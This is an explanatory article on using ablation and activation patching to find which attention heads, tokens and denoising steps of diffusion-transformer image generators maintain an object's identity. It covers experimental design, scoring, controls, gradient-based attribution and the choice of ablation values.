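# Causal Ablation and Activation Patching for Finding What Maintains an Object's Identity During Image Generation

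## What does it mean for part of an image generator to maintain an object?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Many of the leading generators are diffusion transformers, networks that remove the noise a little at a time until an image is left. Given the prompt "An apple", such a network produces an apple. If the prompt changes to "A banana" while the noise, weights and settings stay the same, it produces a banana. Since only the prompt differs, the difference between the two fruits must come from the text, and something inside the network must maintain that difference until the picture is finished. Causal ablation and activation patching are two ways to find what maintains it. Ablation removes an internal signal while the network is generating, and activation patching copies a signal from one run into another, such as from the banana run into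 the apple run. Both methods use the resulting picture as evidence.

"Object identity" here means the kind of object in the picture, such as an apple or a banana. A green apple has the same identity as a red one, and so does an apple with smeared edges. Keeping a particular individual recognisable, such as a user's own dog, is a different research problem. An experiment can turn an apple into a banana, or it can make the apple disappear, leaving a picture of something that neither prompt mentioned. These two results support different conclusions.

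### How the picture gets made

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the basic design. A separate autoencoder compresses a 256 by 256 colour image into a latent, a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. The transformer cuts this grid into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. Patches two positions wide give 256 tokens. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks (28 in the largest model), and a final layer converts them into a prediction of the noise in the latent. The sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent and feeds it back into the same network. Each round of prediction and update is a denoising step. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. Newer models often predict a direction from noise towards image instead of the noise itself, but the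 loop is the same.

Peebles and Xie used a class label to specify what their network should draw. A text-to-image model also needs a text encoder, a language model that turns the prompt into one vector per text token. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical large system. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, encodes the prompt, and an autoencoder handles the pixels. The transformer between them has 20 billion parameters and 60 blocks with 24 attention heads each, so 1,440 heads might be involved in generating the apple. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor with the same three parts but a newer encoder.

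In the standard sampling loop, only the latent passes from one denoising step to the next. The network discards its internal activations and recomputes them at each step, with the same text vectors supplied again. So "maintaining the apple" involves two different processes. Within a step, information about the apple has to get from early blocks to late ones. Between steps, it has to survive in the latent, which is a half-finished picture, or come in from the text again.

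Within a step, we follow the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it for language models, and most of that description also applies to image generators. Each token has a vector, and each block adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting value and everything that earlier blocks have added.

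Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector x by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

A(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds to token i the quantity

W_O · Σⱼ A(i, j) v(j),

a weighted average of the other tokens' values, passed through an output matrix W_O. The heads in a block work in parallel, and their contributions sum. The block's feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. As Elhage and colleagues put it, what a head has added stays in the stream until some later layer actively deletes it.

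In diffusion transformers, each block also rescales its additions by factors that depend on the denoising step, but the result is still a sum. A head in the first block can therefore add apple-specific information to the image tokens, and the fifty-nine later blocks can use it without attending to the word "apple" again. The architecture allows this, but whether trained networks do it is an empirical question.

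### Two ways for text to reach the image

Older diffusion transformers such as PixArt-α use cross-attention. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) explains that in each block the image tokens first attend to one another, and then a second attention layer takes its queries from the image tokens and its keys and values from the text. Block 28 receives the same text vectors as block 1, so the text positions cannot accumulate information about the picture. Any object information that builds up during generation must therefore build up in the image tokens.

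Joint attention removes that restriction. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, puts text and image tokens into one sequence and runs a single attention operation over all of them, so each kind of token attends to both kinds. Text and image tokens still have separate weights. According to *TIDE* (2026), most state-of-the-art models now work this way, including FLUX and Qwen-Image.

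This makes the apple harder to locate, because the text tokens now change from block to block, partly in response to the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that text embeddings inside such a model hold information about the current state of the generated image. A text position may therefore store information that the text encoder never put there. This could also happen at the fixed formatting tokens that some encoders place around the prompt.

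In some models, the prompt can also affect the image by a route other than attention. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) point out that FLUX.1 receives the prompt both as a sequence of token vectors and as a single pooled vector. The model combines the pooled vector with the step number and uses the result to modulate the computation in its blocks. An experimenter who cuts every attention link from image to text still leaves this second route open.

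Most generators also use classifier-free guidance (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). At each denoising step, the sampler obtains one prediction with the prompt, ε(c), and one with an empty prompt, ε(∅). It then uses ε(∅) + s · (ε(c) − ε(∅)), where a scale s above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two predictions and pushes the image harder towards the prompt.

A model's unconditional default is the picture it makes from an empty prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that Qwen-Image's default is a human portrait. In several of their experiments, the image drifts towards that portrait when the apple disappears.

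### Reading, writing, carrying, drawing

Someone who reports that a component "represents the apple" could mean at least four things:

1. It reads the prompt. Through this head, image tokens take in values from the prompt tokens.
2. It writes the object. What it adds to the image tokens makes them apple-specific where they were not before.
3. It carries the object. Apple-specific content sits here at this point in the computation, and later blocks or steps depend on it.
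4. It draws the object. Given that the picture is to be an apple, it supplies the outline, the skin and the way the parts fit together.

One component can do several of these. A cross-attention head in an early block might read and write in a single operation. But a component can also do one without another. A head may put nearly all its attention on the word "apple" and pass on something that later blocks ignore. Another may spread apple-specific content from some image tokens to the rest without attending to the text at all. Carrying depends on tokens as much as on heads, because the content has to be stored in some token's residual stream between blocks.

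Li and colleagues used an apple prompt and a banana prompt to test whether the attention heads that read the prompt most also carry the object's identity. They ran both prompts through a version of Qwen-Image for a single denoising step and ranked the 1,440 heads by how much attention the image tokens paid to the prompt's own words. Then they copied the heads' queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, adding a few more heads each time. When they started with the highest-ranked heads, no banana appeared and the image shifted towards the default portrait. When they started with the lowest-ranked heads, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the heads had been copied. A head's attention to the prompt is evidently a poor guide to whether it can change the fruit. Li and colleagues call the highest-ranked heads "causally inert", which seems a little too strong, since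 copying heads that had no effect should not have shifted the image towards a portrait.

Drawing is the role that experimenters can most easily mistake for carrying. The same study identified heads whose attention stays almost entirely among the image tokens. Silencing even a small fraction of them broke the whole image into incoherent patches. The apple disappeared too, so a score that only measures whether an apple is visible would count these heads as maintaining its identity. The incoherence of the rest of the image is evidence against that reading, because removing a component that specifically carried the apple should leave a coherent picture of something else.

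### Why looking inside is not enough

Attention maps have a long history in image generation and are the obvious place to start, but they show only how a layer weights its inputs, not what information it moves. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plotted, for individual words such as "bear", how strongly each part of the picture attends to that word at successive steps. The same paper describes the attention layer's output as an average of the values, weighted by the map. The map is only the A in the formula above. If a value vector has nothing to do with apples, a large weight on it moves no information about apples. The map also doesn't show what later blocks do with the layer's output.

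Researchers found some years ago that attention maps can mislead about what a language model's predictions depend on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often made little difference, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the ones a task depended on. These results come from text models and do not prove that attention maps mislead in any given image model, but they do mean that nobody can assume the maps are reliable.

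A probe, a more quantitative tool, is a small classifier trained to tell from a network's internal activations whether the run is making an apple or a banana. If it succeeds, the information is present in those activations. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a probe can pick up a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use what the probe decodes. Noise can also mislead a probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) observes that in a finite sample, even a direction the network does not use will have a small correlation with the target, which a loosely constrained probe can exploit.

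Image generation has its own version of this problem. Late in denoising, the latent entering the first block already encodes a fairly clear apple. A probe on the image tokens can then succeed at every depth by detecting the apple that was already in the input, whatever the blocks are doing.

A probe can overstate a component's role or miss it. The clearest demonstration comes from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which used both probes and activation patching on networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

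*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reported a compatible result from ablation. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. Maps and probes are useful for choosing where to intervene, but distinguishing between reading, writing, carrying and drawing requires changing the activation and checking the resulting image. Even then, according to the counting study, a component that changes the answer may only be relaying an intermediate signal.

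### Necessary and sufficient

Interventions can support claims that a component is necessary or sufficient for an object. The component is necessary if removing its contribution, while letting the rest of the network run, makes the object disappear. It is sufficient if copying its activation from an intact run into a run that lost the object brings the object back. Both claims are relative to the prompt, the noise, the denoising steps, and whatever the experimenter substituted for the missing activation.

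*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, matches each claim to a direction of patching. A restoring patch, which puts an intact activation into a run where the object has been lost, tests sufficiency, while a corrupting patch, which puts a foreign activation into an intact run, tests necessity. The apple and banana swap is a corrupting patch, so if the apple vanishes, the patch has disturbed something the apple needed. If a banana appears in its place, the copied activations were also enough to make the rest of the network produce a new object, which is much more informative.

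Sufficiency is easy to show when the patch is large. If the residual streams of all tokens are copied after some block, the remaining blocks will finish the step as they did in the other run, unless the prompt also reaches them by a separate route, as it does in FLUX.1. The interesting findings therefore concern small sets of heads, tokens or blocks.

The two tests can disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows why with a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third, C. If C needs both, a corrupting patch on either A or B breaks the output, so both test as necessary, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, restoring A or B brings the output back, so both test as sufficient, but corrupting just one has no effect because the other is enough. Someone who ran only corrupting patches on this second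 circuit would find C and conclude that A and B were irrelevant.

In an image generator, A and B might be two blocks that each add apple-specific content to the same image tokens. Removing either block alone would leave the apple intact, but removing both would make it disappear.

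## How are ablation and activation patching done while an image is being denoised?

To test whether two blocks back each other up in this way, or whether one head matters at all, an experimenter has to generate the same picture several times and intervene in some of the runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three runs for text models: a clean run, a corrupted run, and a corrupted run in which the experimenter restores one activation from the clean run. Each of these is a single pass through the network. In an image generator, each run is a loop of up to fifty passes, each starting from the latent the previous one produced, and most of the experimental decisions specific to image generators come from this loop.

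### The procedure

For the apple and the banana, activation patching goes like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the object.
2. Draw one sample of starting noise (in practice, fix the random seed) and keep the sampler, the number of steps and the guidance scale the same throughout.
3. Generate the banana and save the activations of interest at every denoising step.
4. Generate the apple without touching anything.
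5. Generate the apple again. When the network reaches the chosen site, overwrite the activation there with the one saved at the same site and step of the banana run.
6. Let the network finish that step and the sampler finish the remaining steps, so that everything downstream can respond.
7. Decode the final latent and compute an object score for all three pictures.
8. Repeat with other sites, other prompt pairs and other noise.

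Ablation follows the same loop without the banana run. The experimenter instead overwrites the activation with zeros, an average or some other neutral value, and choosing that value is a separate problem.

Let a(l, h, i, t) be the activation of head h in block l, at token i and denoising step t, and let S be the set of sites to overwrite. The patched run then uses

ã(l, h, i, t) = r(l, h, i, t) if (l, h, i, t) is in S, and otherwise whatever the network computes there.

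The value r is the activation saved from the banana run for a patch, and the neutral value for an ablation. "Whatever the network computes" differs from the value in the untouched apple run because every site downstream of the patch receives changed inputs. The finished picture therefore reflects both the patch and the whole network's reaction to it, which is the purpose of the method.

Repeated denoising can make patching results misleading. At the first step, both runs start from identical noise, so any difference between their activations comes from the prompts. By step 20, the banana run's latent is a half-finished banana, and an activation saved from its image tokens reflects that latent as well as the prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes the same point about depth, noting that an activation restored late in a network already carries the effects of every intact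 component before it. In an image generator, it also carries the effects of every earlier step. Patching the image tokens at step 20 may therefore produce a banana even at a site that neither takes in information from the prompt nor helps form the object. One solution is to run the apple's current latent through the network with the banana prompt and save the activation from that pass, which requires an extra pass per step.

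### Which prompts to pair

Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Patching between an apple prompt and a banana prompt will not reveal a head that handles "one piece of fruit on a plain background", because that head does the same thing in both runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends exploring with pairs that differ narrowly, then confirming a finding with pairs that vary everything the hypothesis covers. The two prompts should also have the same number of text tokens so that their positions correspond. Image tokens always line up because both runs use the same grid, but the fruit may appear in different parts of it.

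An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods and found that, when they patched feed-forward layers in the language model GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times higher than word swaps. They also tested a smaller model that had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the name placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct one. Noise left their attention split almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, whereas swapping the names only exchanged their roles. Noise therefore removed the information and also disrupted the heads that use it, and Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever possible. I see no reason why their advice should be different for image generation.

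### What to copy

The coarsest patch copies a token's whole residual stream after some block, and finer patches copy only the output of a block or a single head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests starting with coarse patches, moving to finer ones, and ending with path patching, in which the copied activation reaches only one chosen downstream component. Path patching can show whether a head affects the picture directly or through another head.

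Li and colleagues patched individual heads by copying their queries, keys and values. Copying all three for every token gives the same result as copying the head's output, because the attention weights and the values then both come from the banana run. An experimenter can copy only some of them to answer a narrower question. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) looked for the layers that control lettering inside images by saving the keys and values that attention layers compute from one prompt and inserting them while the model generated an image from another. The image tokens kept their own queries but attended to different text. This isolates one block in a cross-attention model but not in a joint-attention model, where patching the text tokens in block 5 also changes what block 6 receives.

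In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how the language model Llama 2 assembles a word from fragments by separately patching an attention head's queries, keys, values and attention patterns. Patching the values produced nearly all of the effect. The other patches made a negligible difference, so patching only attention patterns would have missed the mechanism.

A head's output can also be divided by where it came from. For an image token i, the output is

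W_O · Σ A(i, j) v(j) over text tokens j + W_O · Σ A(i, j) v(j) over image tokens j.

Copying the text sum tests what the head brings in from the text tokens, and copying the image sum tests what it moves within the image. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) uses this division in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With feed-forward networks and attention biases included, there are 1,375 separate components in the first 21 of the model's 24 blocks.

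The experimenter must also decide how many sites to patch at once. Single-site patches are easy to interpret but often too weak to change a picture. Patching a growing set of heads, as Li and colleagues did, will eventually change it, but the result depends on the order in which the heads are added. Their apple became a banana after about 260 heads, but this doesn't show that the 260th head matters more than the others. An experimenter also can't work out the effect of a set by adding up the effects of its parts. In Busigin and Pinter's experiment, patching one head closed 17% of the gap between the two runs and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects.

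### When to copy it

A patch at step 10 can affect step 11 only through the latent. From step 11 onwards, the network is again conditioned on "An apple" and may reverse the patch's effect. An unchanged picture after a one-step patch is therefore weak evidence that the site is irrelevant. Patching the same site at every step prevents this reversal but cannot show when the site mattered.

Yamamoto and colleagues replaced their components at all 28 steps. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, copied text-token activations at one layer of FLUX.2 and at all four steps of its sampler. Li and colleagues avoided having to choose among steps by running only one step of a public version of Qwen-Image, which a group called Wuli had distilled from a 50-step sampler to two steps. This keeps the experiment simple, but it leaves no later steps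 in which the apple prompt could influence the image again, so the 18% figure may not hold for the full sampler.

Classifier-free guidance adds another decision, since each step then contains a pass with the prompt and a pass without it. Suppose a patch shifts the prompted prediction by δ(c) and the unprompted one by δ(∅). From the guidance formula, the combined prediction shifts by

s · δ(c) + (1 − s) · δ(∅).

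With a guidance scale of 4, patching only the prompted pass multiplies the patch's raw effect by four. If the patch shifts both passes equally, the combined shift equals the raw effect. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about the importance of the same head just because they patched different passes. At the first step, copying activations in the unprompted pass does nothing, because the noise and the empty prompt are the same in both runs. At later steps, the unprompted pass of the banana run receives a partly denoised image of a banana, so copying its activations transfers some information about the banana. Yamamoto and colleagues patched both passes.

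### Which direction to copy

The apple and banana swap is nearly symmetrical, but a pair such as "An apple" and an empty prompt is not. With that pair, a restoring patch tests whether an apple appears in the empty-prompt run, and a corrupting patch tests whether the apple disappears from the apple run. Ge and colleagues used this kind of restoring patch. They saved text-token activations while FLUX.2 was editing a reference photograph, then inserted them into a new generation with no photograph and an empty prompt. Any resemblance to the photograph must have come from the activations.

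Much of the language-model literature, including *How to use and interpret activation patching*, calls a restoring patch "denoising" and a corrupting patch "noising". These names can be confusing in image generation, where "denoising" already means what the sampler does at every step.

### How much of the change came across?

Patched pictures often fall somewhere between the two originals, so experimenters need a scale. Let s be an object score, with s(A) its value for the apple run, s(B) for the banana run and s(P) for the patched run. The recovered fraction is

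R = (s(P) − s(A)) / (s(B) − s(A)).

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it moved the score to that of the banana run. Zhang and Nanda normalise their scores this way, and Busigin and Pinter report the same kind of quantity as the percentage of a gap closed.

Here is an invented example. The score is a picture's similarity to the phrase "a banana" minus its similarity to "an apple":

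| Picture | Similarity to "an apple" | Similarity to "a banana" | Score | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple run | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Banana run | 0.21 | 0.31 | +0.10 | 1 |
| Patched run, mostly banana | 0.235 | 0.29 | +0.055 | 0.75 |
| Patched run, human portrait | 0.15 | 0.16 | +0.01 | 0.5 |

The mostly banana picture scores (0.055 + 0.08) / (0.10 + 0.08) = 0.75, which seems right. The portrait scores (0.01 + 0.08) / 0.18 = 0.5, which would suggest a change halfway from apple to banana, but the patch removed the apple and put no banana in its place. Both similarities fell, leaving their difference near zero, which is about halfway between the differences for the two original pictures.

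*How to use and interpret activation patching* warns of this weakness in language models, where a patch that merely damages the model can improve a difference score by lowering the wrong answer's score. The remedy is to check each answer's score separately. For pictures, the experimenter should also record "neither object" as a separate outcome, because a generator that loses the apple often produces a specific alternative, which in Qwen-Image is the portrait.

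Averaging over noise samples can hide differences between the individual pictures. If five samples give a perfect banana and five give a portrait that scores 0.5, the mean is 0.75, the same as for ten mostly banana pictures that each score 0.75. The fraction also becomes unstable when the two original pictures have similar scores, because its denominator is then small. The originals must therefore differ clearly. In Llama 2, Busigin and Pinter accepted only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.30. Yamamoto and colleagues tested their swaps on pairs of original pictures that two separate models could tell apart.

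### What counts as an apple?

No single object score is reliable for every outcome, and the common ones fail in different ways:

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector, as in the GenEval benchmark | Whether a detector finds the named object, in the right number and colour | Objects outside its fixed list; gradual changes; whatever took the object's place |
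| Visual question answering | A vision-language model's answer to a question about the picture | Any outcome that the question does not offer |
| CLIP similarity | How well a picture matches a phrase | A broken picture that keeps the right colours; both similarities falling together |
| DINO similarity | How alike two pictures are in their overall visual features | Whether the object changed or only its surroundings |
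| LPIPS | How far apart two pictures are in the features of an image-recognition network | What either picture shows |

DINO similarity and LPIPS compare pictures with each other but don't identify the objects in them. Li and colleagues used DINO similarity to check whether replacing part of the text input changed the result, and most of their pictures with a similarity below 0.90 still had the right object in the right number. LPIPS can mislead in the same way. When they silenced 360 of Qwen-Image's heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps, the GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 74.7, while the LPIPS distance from the original pictures reached 0.39. The pictures had changed a good deal but mostly still showed what the prompts described. Someone using LPIPS alone might have concluded that those heads maintain the objects.

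Detectors and yes-or-no questions identify the object but miss partial changes. Patching one head might take an image four fifths of the way to a banana without changing the answer. If patching the next head as well changes the answer, that head would seem responsible for the whole change, though it contributed only a small part. A continuous score is therefore better for searching through components one at a time, while a discrete score suits the final check, when the experimenter patches the whole suspected set and expects a clear answer.

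The wording of a question can also hide the most important outcome. Yamamoto and colleagues showed a vision-language model each patched picture and asked which of two subjects it contained, with no option for neither. A separate question checked for broken pictures, defined as ones with no recognisable object or scene. A clean human portrait would pass this check, but the model would still have to label it as one of the two subjects. The model also recorded whether the main subject was a person, an animal, food and so on. That answer would have exposed many such cases, but the researchers did not use it in the success rate. Adding "something else" to the options would easily fix this.

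### Controls

The simplest control is to copy the apple run's own saved activations back into it. The picture should stay the same, apart from tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic. If it doesn't, the patching code has a bug. A second control is to copy the banana run's activations into the apple run at every site. If this doesn't produce the banana, the set of sites is missing a path that affects the image.

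Results can depend on the noise, because a weakly supported apple may survive in one sample and vanish in another. Li and colleagues used a single fixed seed by default. They found the same pattern for other prompt pairs, but the share of heads needed to change the apple could well vary with the noise. Giving the source and target runs different noise may also help. Shared noise isolates the effect of the prompt, but it also makes the two pictures alike in layout before any patching. Ge and colleagues always used different seeds for the two runs, so a property that transferred between them could not have come from shared noise.

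A chosen set of components should be compared with a random set that has the same number of each kind, since one feed-forward network can have a far larger effect than one attention head. Yamamoto and colleagues matched their random set this way and drew it from outside the 64 components they had ranked highest. Swapping the top 32 components changed the main subject in 15 of 16 prompt pairs, while swapping the random ones changed it in 4 of 16.

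Silencing random attention heads sometimes does more damage than silencing selected ones. Li and colleagues silenced 288 heads in Qwen-Image that attend strongly to the prompt, and its GenEval score stayed at 75.5. Silencing 288 random heads lowered the score to 51.3, presumably because a random draw includes many heads that keep the image coherent. Without that comparison, the first result might have suggested that any 288 heads could be silenced without harm.

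Another control is to change the donor, the run that activations are copied from. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of language models, patched the same heads at the same positions from a prompt with the same rule but different words, so any effect that remained could not depend on the particular words. For the fruit, one could copy the same heads' activations from a run that is drawing a cherry. If a cherry appears, the heads carry information about the kind of fruit. If every donor leads to the same portrait, the patch is only disrupting the computation.

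Results from small samples need confidence intervals. Ge and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals, which stay between 0% and 100% and remain sensible even when every trial succeeds. For example, when their judge saw a property in all 320 pictures, the interval's lower bound was 98.8%. Applied to Yamamoto and colleagues' 16 pairs, the same formula gives 72% to 99% for the chosen components and 10% to 49% for the random ones. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is real, but the percentages are known only roughly.

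A search over many heads can pick out some by chance. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies at least two standard deviations from the average head's. If the effects of 1,440 heads followed a bell curve, about 65 would pass that test. The rule is useful for making a shortlist, which the experimenter should then test on new prompts and new noise. Yamamoto and colleagues did this by ranking components on one set of prompt pairs and swapping them on another.

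### What an exhaustive search costs

Qwen-Image has 1,440 attention heads, so a 50-step sampler gives 1,440 × 50 = 72,000 combinations of head and step for one prompt pair and one noise sample. Treating tokens separately would increase this number.

If the experimenter stores the apple run's latents, each patched run can start at the step being patched, so it needs 25.5 steps on average. The search then takes 1,836,000 denoising steps, as many as 36,720 complete pictures. At an assumed ten seconds per picture, that is a little over four days on one machine. Repeating the search for twenty prompt pairs with five noise samples each would take more than a year. Patching each head at all steps together requires only 1,440 pictures, or about four hours.

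In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared search methods for language models that use less compute. One method patches random subsets of components and estimates each component's effect as the average result for subsets that include it minus the average for subsets that don't. Another patches components in groups, then splits only the groups with large effects. Both methods assume that effects roughly add up, which is not true when two attention heads can stand in for each other.

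### Estimating the effect from gradients

The cheapest method that Kramár and colleagues tested, and the best overall, was attribution patching. Instead of patching each site, it uses the slope of the score to predict what a patch would do:

estimated effect = (a_banana − a_apple) · ∂s/∂a,

with the gradient ∂s/∂a taken in the apple run. In a language model, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every site at once. The experimenter then patches the most promising sites for real.

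The gradient is harder to compute for an image generator because the score depends on the finished picture. The backward pass has to run through every remaining denoising step, multiplying derivatives, and the product can grow or shrink out of control. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this by training a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's activations at step 6 of 28. Their score was how strongly the language model, given those activations, favoured one answer over another, such as one main subject over another. The backward pass then had to run through only part of a single denoising step. They also averaged the gradient over 32 points between the two runs' inputs, which gives steadier estimates than the gradient at a single point.

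Real swaps supported the ranking. For the main subject, swapping the top 4, 8, 16 and 32 components produced the other subject in 50%, 69%, 81% and 94% of pairs, while swapping random components never did so in more than 25%. However, a simpler ranking, which used a vision-language model on a preview of the picture decoded at step 6, did equally well up to 16 components. At 32 components, it produced the other subject in two fewer of the 16 pairs. For object identity, the experiment therefore supports gradient-based ranking in general more than it supports the specially trained reader.

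Gradients can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and gives one of them 99.97% of its attention. The slope there is almost zero, so a gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect on the attention might be 0.3 percentage points when the actual effect is 88. Such heads occur in image generators. Li and colleagues measured one in Qwen-Image that put 99.8% of its attention on five formatting tokens. To correct for saturation, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them.

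The other cause of missed components is cancellation. If a component raises the score directly but lowers it through a later layer, a small error in either estimate can make the total effect appear to be zero. The proposed remedy is to repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. Misses are more serious than false alarms because real patching exposes false alarms, but it is only run on shortlisted components.

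Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors get. Across 14 combinations of language model and task, the average error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. They traced most of it to the way the rest of the network bends the effect of a patch, not to the patched component itself. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the leading error is

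½ δᵀHδ,

which takes one extra backward pass to compute. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, though only 36% of the components it flagged were badly wrong. Adding the term to the estimate usually helped, but in one combination of model and task, where the patches moved the activations unusually far, it raised the average error from 22% to 47%. Splitting each of those patches into five smaller moves brought the average down to 18%.

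A cruder check is to calculate the estimate twice, once with the gradient from the clean run and once with the gradient from the corrupted run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a study of vision-language models, used both versions. If the network's response were linear, the two estimates would be equal and opposite, so a large mismatch means that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the effect of changing fully to the other.

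Zhang and Wang's measurements come from language models, where a patch's effect passes only through the remaining layers. In an image generator, the effect also passes through all the remaining denoising steps, so it has many more chances to depart from the linear estimate that gradients give. Gradients can narrow 72,000 candidates to a few dozen, but only running the patches can show which of those change the fruit.

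## What should replace an activation that has been removed?

Ablation has no second run, such as the banana run, to supply the new activation, so the experimenter has to pick a vector that stands for "nothing", and that choice can determine the result.

### The candidates

Let a(x) be a component's activation on input x, where x means the prompt together with the starting noise, and let X′ be another input drawn at random from a reference set. The usual replacements are:

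| Replacement | Value put in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | E[a(X′)] | Does it matter how this run differs from the average run? |
| Noise | A random draw with the same mean and variance as a(X′) | Does anything matter beyond the activation's typical size and spread? |
| Resample | a(X′) | Does it matter that the value comes from this run and not another? |
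| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one thing changed | Does that one thing matter? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the network do without information from this component? |

The last entry comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define it as

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

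where M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Li and Janson want the least harmful constant because a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by making the input look like a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Neither zero nor a* carries information about the input, so if zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage cannot come from lost information.

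The extra damage is large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward layers of the language model GPT-2 small, one at a time, while it completed sentences with one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling, and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Resampling probably increases the loss more than mean ablation because each donor adds specific information about another sentence.

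Zeroing needs no reference set and is easy to code, and it is still common in work on generators. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) zeroes the output of cross-attention heads in a video model, by default at every denoising step.

### Why zero is not neutral

Suppose one number in an activation always lies between 8 and 12, and a later layer subtracts 10 from it and uses the result, which normally lies between −2 and 2. Replacing the number with its mean, 10, removes all the information it carried and gives a result of 0, which is within the normal range. Replacing it with zero removes the same information but gives −10, which is far outside that range. If the image is then badly distorted, the cause may be the −10 and not the missing information.

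*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, decomposes an activation into a mean and a deviation, a(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For object identity, δ(x) is the part of interest, because μ is the same for apples and bananas and so cannot distinguish them. The network may still need μ to generate an image at all.

The mean activation μ depends on the reference set. If every reference prompt asks for an apple, μ encodes the apple, and mean ablation will not remove it. Optimal ablation has the same weakness, since the least harmful constant for a set of apple prompts is one that also encodes an apple. The reference prompts therefore have to vary the object. Mean ablation can also be too weak to be useful. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished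 one group of heads from another.

### Register tokens in DINO

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of the problem in vision models. DINO models recognise images and do not generate them. They turn a picture into vectors, which small classifiers then use for particular tasks. Each model has tokens for patches of the picture and a summary token. Some versions have four registers, which are extra learned tokens with no position in the picture.

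Parodi and colleagues overwrote the registers after every block in four ways. They used zeros, averages for each layer over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers of other images in the same batch. For the small version of DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, the scores in per cent were:

| Registers | Classification | Patch matching | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
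| Untouched | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Averages | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| From other images | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

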